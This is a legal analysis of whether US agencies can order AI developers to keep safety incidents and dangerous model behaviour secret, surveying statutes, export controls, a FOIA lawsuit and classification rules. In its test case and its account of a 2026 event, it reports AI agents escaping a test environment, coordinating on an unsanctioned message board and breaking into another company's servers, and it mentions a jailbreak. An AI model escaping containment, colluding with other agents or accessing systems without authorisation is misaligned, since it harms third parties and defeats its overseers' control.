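# Legal limits on government secrecy orders covering AI safety incidents and dangerous model behaviour

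## What is a government secrecy order, and has one been used on an AI developer?

A secrecy order is a binding government command not to disclose specified information. Lawyers also call it a nondisclosure order or a gag order. Governments have used such orders for decades on banks, telephone companies and inventors, usually to protect an investigation or a military technology. Developers of advanced AI models now hold information that a government might want to keep secret for similar reasons, for example that a model broke into a computer network during a test or can guide a user through an attack. No known court decision deals with a secrecy order on an AI developer, so most of the law on the subject comes from other industries and applies to AI only by analogy.

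Such an order could cover a safety incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted outside what its developer authorised. For example, a model might delete a customer's records against instructions. An order could also cover dangerous model behaviour, meaning a capability or tendency, found in testing or use, that could cause serious harm even if no incident has occurred. A model that gives working help with a cyberattack in a laboratory test has shown such behaviour. Silence is easier to enforce about behaviour found in testing, because the developer may be the only party that knows about it, while an incident usually has outside witnesses, such as the victim and its customers.

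### Five routes to secrecy

The public may not learn of an incident even when there is no secrecy order. Information about AI systems stays hidden in at least five ways, which differ in who stays silent and what law applies.

The most straightforward kind of government secrecy order is a binding one, in which an official with legal power orders someone to stay silent and can seek a penalty if they disobey. A familiar American example is the secrecy order that usually accompanies a national security letter, which the FBI issues without a judge's approval to demand customer records.

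Classification, by contrast, is the executive's marking of information as secret for national security. It binds those who agreed to protect the information, chiefly officials and contractors with security clearances. An engineer at a private laboratory who has signed no such agreement is not bound in the same way, even if the government judges her model against a classified benchmark.

A developer may also agree by contract to keep information secret in exchange for government money, access or cooperation, in which case its duty of secrecy comes from its own agreement.

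An informal request, such as a phone call from an official asking a company to hold off, has no legal force. The company may still comply because it wants government business or fears the consequences of refusing. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the companies that cooperate with the White House on model reviews want to be in the government's "good graces". Axios' earlier article *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described a wider pattern of interventions that target single companies and follow no published rules. Such requests leave few written records, so they are hard to count or contest.

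Lastly, the government may withhold its own findings, as when an agency tests a model or receives a developer's report and publishes nothing. The developer remains free to speak. The public can seek disclosure through political pressure or by requesting federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Congress may not be told either. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident.

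An agency can use more than one of these routes in the same case. It might begin with a request, then sign a contract and classify its own file on the matter, without issuing an order.

### Two legal questions

A company that receives a secrecy order can contest it on two grounds. The first is that no statute authorises the agency to command silence about this kind of information. Federal agencies have no general authority to give orders to private companies. An executive order, in which the president directs the government's own departments, does not supply that authority unless a statute or the constitution already gives it to the president. Just Security argued that the administration could not have required companies to get a licence before releasing AI models without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. Applying this argument to secrecy orders is an inference,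 but a small one, because a command to stay silent burdens a private company just as a licensing rule does.

The other ground is the US First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. A secrecy order appears on its face to be a prior restraint, meaning a government act that forbids speech before it happens rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

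A secrecy order needs a statute that authorises it and must also comply with the First Amendment, and it can meet one requirement without meeting the other. If Congress plainly authorised an agency to silence AI developers permanently, a court could still strike the statute down under the First Amendment. An agency could also issue a brief, narrow order that the First Amendment would tolerate, but lose in court because no statute authorised it.

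Both questions arise most directly with a binding order. If the developer signed a contract, a court would also consider its terms. If an official merely made a request, the dispute would be about whether the request was really a threat. If the government withholds its own records, the developer's rights are barely relevant, and the dispute is about what FOIA requires the agency to release.

### The test case

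In a hypothetical incident, a developer is testing a new model in a closed environment, a group of computers that should have no route to the outside. The model gets out and enters another company's system through an unpatched flaw, a software weakness that nobody has yet fixed on that system. The developer discovers what happened, and a federal agency tells it to say nothing.

Until the agency intervenes, the test case closely resembles a real event of July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and gained unauthorised access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a non-profit group's filing in a lawsuit over government secrecy about AI, summarises the event. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent evaluation organisations that OpenAI had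 invited in, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that some 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

The instruction to "say nothing" covers all five layers of information in the test case, and the reasons for hiding each layer differ.

| Layer | What it contains | Why an agency might want to hide it | Who has most use for it |
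|---|---|---|---|
| The incident | A model left its test environment and entered another company's system | News of it could prompt others to look for the weakness | The public, legislators, other developers |
| The model's conduct | The steps the model took, and whether it tried to conceal them | An attacker could copy the method | Safety researchers and developers of similar models |
| Those affected | The company whose system the model entered, and its customers | Publicity could invite further attacks on them | The company itself and the people whose data it holds |
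| The technical flaw | The weakness in the software, and how to exploit it | Attackers could use it until a repair is in place | The software's maker and everyone who runs it |
| The order | That an agency commanded silence, and under what authority | Its existence could reveal an investigation | Courts, legislators, the press |

The argument for secrecy is strongest for the technical flaw, and it weakens once users have installed a repair. The flaw is a much weaker reason to stop the developer from warning other laboratories that a model of this kind tried to leave its test environment. But disclosing one detail can reveal another. If the developer names the victim, a skilled reader may work out which software it runs and start searching there for the flaw. Even a general account of the incident could reveal the victim if it includes a date. An agency could cite these risks to defend a broad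 order, and the developer would answer that it can describe the incident vaguely enough to be safe.

If the developer also may not reveal that an agency has silenced it, outsiders will assume that it has nothing to report. Customers cannot allow for the missing information, and newspapers and legislators cannot ask whether the agency had the power to suppress it.

### The United States record in 2026

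In 2026 the American government began to intervene directly in the release of AI models, and it did much of this out of public view. It used most of the five routes.

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones, which the order calls "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model, subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licensing or preclearance requirement for the "development,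 publication, release, or distribution" of new models. It does not cover what a company may tell the public about a model's misbehaviour, and nothing else in the order expressly empowers an agency to silence a developer. An agency that wanted to do so would need authority from a statute.

The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. The report, carried by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. CAISI, a Commerce Department unit, tests AI models before release and had published findings on what they could do. White House officials had also told it to remove an announcement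 that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. A White House spokeswoman responded by praising Cairncross and saying that the whole administration was working closely together. The report quotes no denial from her.

If the account is right, the government is withholding its own findings. An administration can generally decide what its agencies publish, and an instruction to CAISI does not bar OpenAI or Google from speaking. But it does deprive the public of an independent source. If the developer in the test case had shared its evidence with CAISI, the public could no longer expect to hear about it from CAISI and would have only the developer's own account.

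The government took its most forceful step on 12 June. It directed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to restrict access to its most powerful models to US nationals, according to Albergotti's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). The restriction also covered Anthropic's own staff, many of whom are foreign. Anthropic said the government claimed to have found a "jailbreak", a way for users to get around some of the safeguards on the model Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was not serious enough to justify the restriction. It then disabled Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all customers, according to DiMolfetta's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026).

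Protect Democracy alleges that the directive came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and that the worldwide suspension followed within ninety minutes. It also alleges that nobody had used this export-control authority before to control access to an AI model. It says that Mythos 5 returned at first only to a limited set of "trusted partners", whom the government has not named, and that the bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June.

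This directive is the closest thing in the public record to a secrecy order on an AI developer over dangerous model behaviour, but it was not a secrecy order. It limited who could use the models. Anthropic announced it in a blog post the same day, openly disagreed with it and described the government's reason for it. Public accounts do not show whether the government asked for silence. If it did, Anthropic did not consider itself bound by the request. Silence would have done little to hide the directive, because customers around the world had lost access to a product they were using. The test case has no such visible effect, so an agency could expect an order there to keep the matter secret for longer.

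Later in June, administration officials pressed OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of administration-approved partners, PYMNTS reported. Protect Democracy alleges, "on information and belief", that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government to limit distribution of its most advanced models. The phrase means the plaintiff believes the claim but has not yet proved it. The pressure concerned release, and neither account mentions a promise to keep quiet about incidents. The episode does show how a company may accept a restriction without receiving an order it could challenge in court.

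On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. A developer might report a flaw like the one in the test case to it. Protect Democracy alleges that the White House did not name any participating company, terms of participation or legal authority for the programme, so outsiders cannot tell whether participants have promised to keep what they submit confidential.

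*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House had met the 1 August deadline for the review framework but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. In an Axios report quoted by Protect Democracy, an unnamed official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor reported that officials briefed a handful of technology firms and told them that the framework would stay private. Some in the industry worried that companies that were not briefed would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Under the one term that emerged, reported by Axios, the framework is not to be read as restricting open models, which anyone can download, after their release.

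The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether they had taken part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had nonetheless said publicly that his company submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". It is unknown whether OpenAI could also disclose a dangerous behaviour that government testers had found, because the answer may be in the unpublished text.

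### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy asked four government offices for the framework and related records on 7 August and sued them on 1 September in federal court in Washington. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quoted the group's central phrase, a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The group wanted the records released quickly, arguing that each new model goes through the review under rules outsiders cannot assess, and that several more will have gone through by the time an ordinary FOIA case ends. It also contrasted the government's silence with the Hugging Face episode, where detailed public reports appeared within about six weeks.

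The complaint gives one side's account. Its dates for the executive order and the June directive match other sources, but its claims about private agreements and a lack of legal authority remain allegations.

In mid-September the plaintiff narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms GOLD EAGLE gives to companies, the identities of the trusted partners, and records showing the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the government refused the entire request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the plaintiff. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on the small news site Bot Mutiny, gives the details, based on the government's letter and its index of withheld documents.

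The index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI laboratories identifying the trusted partners who may use a covered model early. The last is a draft executive order from May, which includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. The government identified this draft as its record on the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE, and withheld it as privileged. Outsiders therefore cannot see the government's own view on whether a statute supports either programme.

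The government relied on three FOIA exemptions to withhold the framework itself. One of them, Exemption 1, protects information that the executive has properly classified for national security. Its use here is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August and with Protect Democracy's statement that it seeks no classified material. Perhaps the official spoke imprecisely, or only part of the document is classified, or it was marked classified later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed, and the framework remained unpublished as of its report on 6 November.

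A win for the plaintiff would make the rules of the review public. It would not decide whether the government may bar a developer from speaking, because FOIA governs the release of government records and the plaintiff is not itself barred from speaking.

### Has any government forbidden disclosure of an AI incident?

No government is publicly known to have ordered an AI developer to keep a safety incident or a dangerous model behaviour secret. The US government's interventions in 2026 restricted access to models, stopped a government unit from publishing and kept a government document private. Anthropic could still describe the directive it received, and OpenAI could publish a long account of its models' attack on another company.

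The absence of a known order is weak evidence that none exists. An order can prohibit a company from disclosing the order itself, as those attached to national security letters commonly do, so outsiders couldn't distinguish a company that obeyed one from a company with nothing to disclose. The public would normally learn of such an order only if someone leaked it, a judge allowed a court challenge to become public, or the government later released the company from it. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack is better evidence, but only about one event. It suggests that no effective order covered the matters OpenAI published in August, but it cannot show whether another developer, with an incident that no outsider noticed, has received an instruction like the one in the test case.

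## Which US laws could an agency use to silence a developer?

An agency that wanted to silence an AI developer would have to base its order on a narrow secrecy law. Congress passed most of these laws to protect investigations, weapons technology or particular industries. It has never given an agency a general power to order companies to keep quiet about the dangers of their own products.

### Why an agency needs a statute

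In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from halting production. The companies sued, and two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the president. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave the president that power.

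Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the case. Jackson wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. He put Truman's seizure in the weakest category because Congress had provided other ways to handle such disputes.

An agency that silenced a developer without statutory authority would probably argue that Congress has not addressed AI incidents, so the president's responsibility for national security authorizes the order. The developer would reply that Truman made much the same argument in wartime and lost. It could add that Congress put limits in each secrecy law it passed for particular industries, and that an order based on presidential power alone would evade them. No court is known to have ruled on this argument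 for AI, but the developer seems to have the stronger case. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) predicted that courts would immediately block a compulsory licensing scheme for AI models if it had no plausible statutory basis, and that even a Supreme Court sympathetic to Trump would not rush to approve it.

The agency also cannot count on courts to accept a broad reading of an old statute. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading.

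### Orders that protect an investigation

The Stored Communications Act governs how investigators obtain emails and other customer records from the companies that hold them. Under 18 USC 2705(b), part of that Act, a government body that serves a warrant, subpoena or court order on such a company can ask a judge to forbid the company to tell anyone about the demand. The judge must agree if there is reason to believe that disclosure would endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, lead to evidence being destroyed or witnesses being intimidated, or otherwise seriously jeopardise an investigation or unduly delay a trial. A company that disobeys can be held in contempt of court. The secrecy order attached to a national security letter has a similar effect.

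The provision applies to companies that carry electronic communications or offer computer storage and processing to the public. An AI company that stores its customers' chats probably qualifies, although Congress did not have chatbots in mind when it passed the Act in 1986.

Such an order bars the developer only from revealing that the demand exists. Suppose investigators serve a warrant for the account of a customer who used a model to attack a bank. The developer can still publish what its own engineers have learned about the model's ability to attack banks, as long as the publication doesn't reveal the warrant.

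An agency would have even less basis for silencing the developer in the test case, because the model was being tested internally and there is no customer account to search. Prosecutors would more likely send the developer a grand jury subpoena for its own logs. Rule 6(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure imposes secrecy on the jurors, the prosecutors and the court's staff, but not on witnesses, so the developer could talk about the subpoena and everything in the logs.

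Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has a similar limit. It lets the government compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the company a written directive, and the company must help in a way that protects "the secrecy of the acquisition". It must also keep any records about the collection under government-approved security procedures. The company can challenge the directive before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which can hold it in contempt if it disobeys an order to comply.

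In April 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that can receive a directive, after the surveillance courts had held that an unnamed company fell outside the old definition. The new definition includes any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with a few exceptions such as restaurants, hotels and private homes. An AI developer that runs its own servers is probably covered, and so is the data centre it rents from. The secrecy duty still covers only the surveillance of foreigners, so it would not extend to a developer's discovery that its model had broken into another company.

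The same 2024 law extended section 702 only until April 2026. After that date, the government can serve a directive only if Congress has extended the section again or a yearly certification that the court approved before the deadline is still in effect.

### Export controls

Export controls are better suited to silencing a developer, because they cover information as well as goods. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a company may need a licence from the Commerce Department to send controlled technology abroad or share it with a foreigner inside the United States. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

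The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as a confidential written notice that the company now needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government does not publish these letters and has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers, mainly in China, who might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction.

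The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was a letter of this kind, but it went much further than earlier ones, covering every foreigner in the world instead of a few named buyers. The bureau issued it without consulting other agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had been necessary, S&P Global (2026) reported. Rep. Liccardo, a California Democrat, had written to Commerce within a week of the directive to question what he described as a significant new use of export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

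A letter's confidentiality seems to restrict the government more than the company that receives it. Anthropic announced its letter the day it arrived, and Bloomberg published the text four days later. The Act's confidentiality clause limits what officials may release about licence applications and similar filings, but it does not stop an exporter from describing its dealings with the bureau.

An export restriction could still work as a secrecy order, because nobody can post a report on the internet and keep foreigners from reading it. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its models and said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). If Commerce required the developer in the test case to get a licence before sharing its findings with any foreigner, the developer could not lawfully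 publish them without one, assuming the findings were controlled technology. Commerce could also choose who could see them, as it did with Mythos 5 when a second letter, dated 26 June, exempted the trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff.

This argument is weakest in assuming that the findings are controlled technology. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown pointed out that the letter to Anthropic did not identify any item for which the models were necessary. An agency could more easily identify such an item for a working method of breaking into computers, since the export rules already list technology for developing "intrusion software". But those entries expressly exclude responses to cyber incidents and vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it. The developer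 could therefore send the details to the software's maker, even if the maker's engineers were abroad.

The export control rules also exclude unclassified technology that someone has already made available to the public without restrictions on its further spread, for example at an open conference or on a website (15 CFR 734.7). They contain no general requirement to get a licence before publishing. However, Commerce can narrow this exclusion by regulation, and has already done so for some encryption software and for files that let a machine make a gun. It could try to add a similar exception for computer exploits, subject to the First Amendment. An exception for accounts of how an AI model behaved would be much harder to defend, because such accounts do not help anyone build a controlled item.

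Lawyers have mostly argued about a different weakness in the Anthropic letter, which is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review doubted that it does. A user who asks a model a question never sees its code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In 2016 the bureau explained that merely having potential access to technology is not a "release" of it. Commerce could reply that access eventually gives away the technology, because rivals can train their own models on a large number of answers, a technique known as distillation. But under the export rules, sharing the machine-readable form of a program with a foreigner in the United States isn't an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

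Mayer Brown added that the bureau had published three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside its control. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau that power. This suggests that the bureau did not already have it, but only weakly, since courts give little weight to bills that have not passed.

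These objections would help the developer in the test case less than they helped Anthropic. A report that contains working exploit code does give that code to its readers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, whose theory Harvard Law Review discusses, has suggested that a model's individual outputs might count as technology if they supply information needed to build controlled items. His theory fits a published exploit better than a ban on a whole model. It does not fit a statement that a model left its test environment, because that statement does not help anyone build anything.

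No court is known to have ruled on the Anthropic letter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review, the usual basis for challenging an agency, so a developer who challenged a similar order would have to argue that it went beyond the statute altogether or violated the Constitution.

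### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate transactions once he has declared a national emergency over an unusual threat from abroad. Most American sanctions are based on it, and its maximum criminal penalties are the same as those for export violations. It applies to anyone subject to American jurisdiction, but only to transactions with a foreign element, such as those involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. It therefore usually does not cover an American company telling the American public about its own model.

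Congress has also largely exempted information from the Act. Under the Berman Amendment, 50 USC 1702(b)(3), the president may not use these powers to regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", in any format. In 2020 two federal courts relied on this clause when they stopped the first Trump administration from banning TikTok under IEEPA. Exceptions include acts that the espionage laws forbid and some material under export controls for reasons of non-proliferation or counter-terrorism. The Treasury also reads the exemption to cover only material that already exists, a condition that a finished incident report would meet. Harvard Law Review judged IEEPA an even weaker basis than export controls for the restrictions on Anthropic, and noted that the Treasury office that runs sanctions has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

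Whether an agency could use the Defense Production Act to silence a developer is a closer question, and depends on the Act's wording. Section 705 lets the president collect information from companies for the national defence. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Act to order developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under section 705(d), information obtained in this way "shall not be published or disclosed" if the president deems it confidential or the company that supplied it asks for confidential treatment. The president can lift the ban if he finds that secrecy would harm the national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks the ban faces up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

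An agency could argue that "any person" includes the developer. It would demand the incident report under section 705, have the president deem it confidential, and then claim that nobody may publish it, including the company that wrote it. This reading is possible but strained, because the developer knew the facts before anyone asked and so did not obtain them under section 705. The clause also lets the supplier request secrecy, which makes most sense if its purpose is to protect companies from leaks by officials. A judge who found both readings possible would have good reason to avoid the one that lets the government silence a company about any information by asking for it first. The better reading is that the clause binds officials and others who receive the information from the government, although no known court decision settles whether it covers a company's own findings.

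Like section 702, this power expires unless Congress renews it. The 2018 extension ran until September 2025, so a demand made now depends on a later renewal.

### Industries that must hide their own weaknesses

Under laws passed by Congress, private companies in transport and nuclear power must keep quiet about weaknesses in their own security, including some that they discovered themselves. An agency would need Congress to pass a similar law for AI.

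Under 49 USC 114(r), the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) makes rules against disclosing information whose release would harm transport security, which it calls Sensitive Security Information. The rules bind airlines, airports, ship owners and many others, along with their staff and contractors. They cover security plans and threat reports. They also cover assessments of a company's vulnerabilities if a federal agency ordered, funded, approved or holds them, or if the company will give them to the agency for a federal security programme. An airline that finds a gap in its own passenger screening and reports it under such a programme may have to keep the details from the public. A company that discloses protected information faces a civil penalty.

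TSA has also applied the regime to computer security. In July 2021, two months after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, the agency ordered pipeline companies to strengthen their defences against hackers and treated the order as protected information. It published a revised version in 2022.

Since 2009 Congress has barred officials from using the label to conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to "a person, organization, or agency", to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection for transport security. A developer under a similar law could use such a clause to contest an order meant to spare an agency criticism, but it would have to prove that motive.

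An agency may label information as protected only after someone has disclosed it, as happened to Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal. In 2003 he told a reporter that TSA planned to cut marshals from overnight flights to save money. TSA fired him, and only afterwards formally decided that the information had been protected. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that he could still claim protection under federal whistleblower law. That law excludes disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", but the Court found that TSA's ban came from a regulation, which did not meet that test. The ruling concerned a government employee, so it would not directly protect an engineer at a private company.

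Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act protects Safeguards Information, which is unclassified detail about how a nuclear plant guards its nuclear material and vital equipment. It is different from Restricted Data, the information about nuclear weapons that is secret from its creation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may prohibit disclosure of Safeguards Information if release could reasonably be expected to make theft or sabotage significantly more likely. The prohibition applies to any person, "whether or not a licensee of the Commission", and the Commission's rules extend it to anyone who produces, receives or acquires the information. Violators face civil fines, and wilful violators can be prosecuted.

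The Commission's rules protect the parts of inspection reports and audits that reveal defects a plant has not yet corrected. Once the plant has fixed a defect, the Commission considers whether disclosure would still expose other plants with similar security. A similar rule for AI could keep a software flaw secret until users had installed the fix, and then require a review of whether it should stay secret.

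Section 147 requires the Commission to apply the minimum restrictions needed and to report every quarter on what it has protected and why, in a form the public can request. Unlike the transport statute, it does not list forbidden motives, such as preventing embarrassment. The public report may be the more useful safeguard against misuse, because outsiders can check it without having to prove what an official was thinking.

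### The laws applied to the test case

| Law | Whom it binds | What it covers | Does it reach facts the developer found itself? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored Communications Act, 18 USC 2705(b) | Communications and computing providers that receive a demand for data | The existence of the demand | No | Contempt of court |
| FISA section 702 | Communications providers, widely defined since 2024 | The surveillance and the provider's help with it | No | Contempt of court |
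| Export controls | Anyone who exports controlled technology or shares it with foreigners | Technology needed for a controlled item, unless it is already public | Possibly for exploit code, but not for a general account | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| IEEPA | Anyone subject to US jurisdiction | Transactions with a foreign element; most information is exempt | Almost certainly not | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
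| Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Officials and others who receive the information from the government, on the better reading | Confidential information that the government has collected | Probably not | Up to $10,000 and one year in prison |
| Sensitive Security Information | Transport companies and others with access to the information | Details that would harm transport security | Yes, for a covered company's own weaknesses | Civil penalty |
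| Safeguards Information | Any person who produces or acquires it | Details of security at nuclear sites | Yes | Civil fines; prosecution if wilful |

If the victim in the test case is an ordinary business, none of these laws clearly lets an agency stop the developer from saying that the incident happened or describing how the model behaved. The agency's best argument is that working exploit code for the technical flaw is controlled technology and that publishing it would count as exporting it. Even if a court agreed, the developer could leave the code out and publish the rest. Naming the victim might break a contract or a privacy law, but none of the laws in the table forbids it. An order under the Stored Communications Act could stop the developer only from disclosing a demand for customer data.

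A developer may face secrecy rules if its model attacks an organisation in a protected industry. If the model breaks into a nuclear plant's network and copies its security plan, the developer has acquired Safeguards Information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can then forbid it to disclose the plan, even if it has never held a nuclear licence. The law is less clear if the victim is an airport, because a flaw that the model found by accident is not obviously information from a federal security programme. Information about the flaw might become protected if the developer sent its analysis to TSA for use in such a programme. In either case, the secrecy would cover the victim's defences, so the developer could probably still disclose that its model had escaped and attacked an unnamed organisation.

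If a developer applied for a patent, the government could also use the Invention Secrecy Act to order it not to disclose the invention. But a developer has little reason to seek one for an accident.

### Bills that might fill the gap

The American AI Security Act is the bill that would give the government the most access to a developer's findings. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reported that it would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do so, with one possible extension of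 another 30. New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation* reported the same time limit when Gottheimer announced the bill in September.

MeriTalk mentions no power to forbid disclosure, though a news summary could easily omit a confidentiality clause. The bill could still lead a developer to stay silent, because developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, unless the government missed its deadline. If the NSA recommended not publishing a dangerous behaviour, the developer would have a strong commercial reason to agree. Whether the bill would allow such a recommendation depends on how a court read the bill's purpose. A recommendation to fix the behaviour would fit a pre-release safety review much better than one to conceal it.

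Other bills would give officials power over models but not over speech. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would let the Commerce Secretary issue an "emergency order" to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a slowdown or shutdown of a dangerous system, according to a July announcement from the Office of Rep. Lieu. An official with either power might want secrecy while the order took effect. But the listed powers concern running a model, and under *Youngstown* an agency could not add a power to silence the company that runs it on its own authority.

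Several bills would require developers to tell the government more. Under S. 2938, a Senate bill whose text Congress.wiki reproduces, developers would have to give the Energy Department detailed information about their advanced systems or pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering dangerous activity, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The newspaper adds that the bill would protect sensitive, classified and security-relevant information. Such clauses usually restrict the officials who receive a report. Congress would need much clearer language to stop a developer from publishing what it had reported, and the dispute over section 705(d) shows why drafters should state whom the clause binds.

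None of these bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in September, and Crowell & Moring expected divided government to make the fate of any AI legislation in the new Congress uncertain. Some advocates want that Congress to rule out secret restrictions from the start. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but proposes mandatory disclosure and court review for every use of it, whatever statute the government relies on.

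## Can the government classify what a private laboratory learns about its own model?

The government usually cannot classify what a developer learns about its own model. The president's classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, which normally excludes a private laboratory's own test results. The rules may cover those results if the developer did the work for an agency or built on an agency's secrets. Information about nuclear weapons is an exception, because Congress made it secret even when a private citizen works it out alone.

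### How an official classifies information

The classification rules come from President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order is still in force, and the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives set new appeal procedures under it on 17 August (ISOO, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* calls nuclear weapons information the most notable exception to a system that rests almost entirely on executive orders. A president can therefore change most of the rules without Congress.

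The only people who may classify information are the president, the vice president, the agency heads and officials whom the president designates, and officials who have received the power from them in writing. Each must take yearly training that includes how to avoid needless classification. A government tester who thinks a model's behaviour is too dangerous to publish has to persuade one of these officials to classify it.

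The official must then place the information in one of eight categories. Two that suit AI well are scientific or technological matters and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, both as they relate to national security. A model's method of breaking into a power company's network could fall into either, so the subject-matter requirement would rarely prevent classification.

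The official must also decide that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, meaning the country's defence or foreign relations, and must be able to "identify or describe the damage". A fear that the public will lose confidence in AI would not be enough. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected damage is ordinary, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify, the official is supposed to leave the information unclassified, although the order gives nobody a right to enforce that rule in court.

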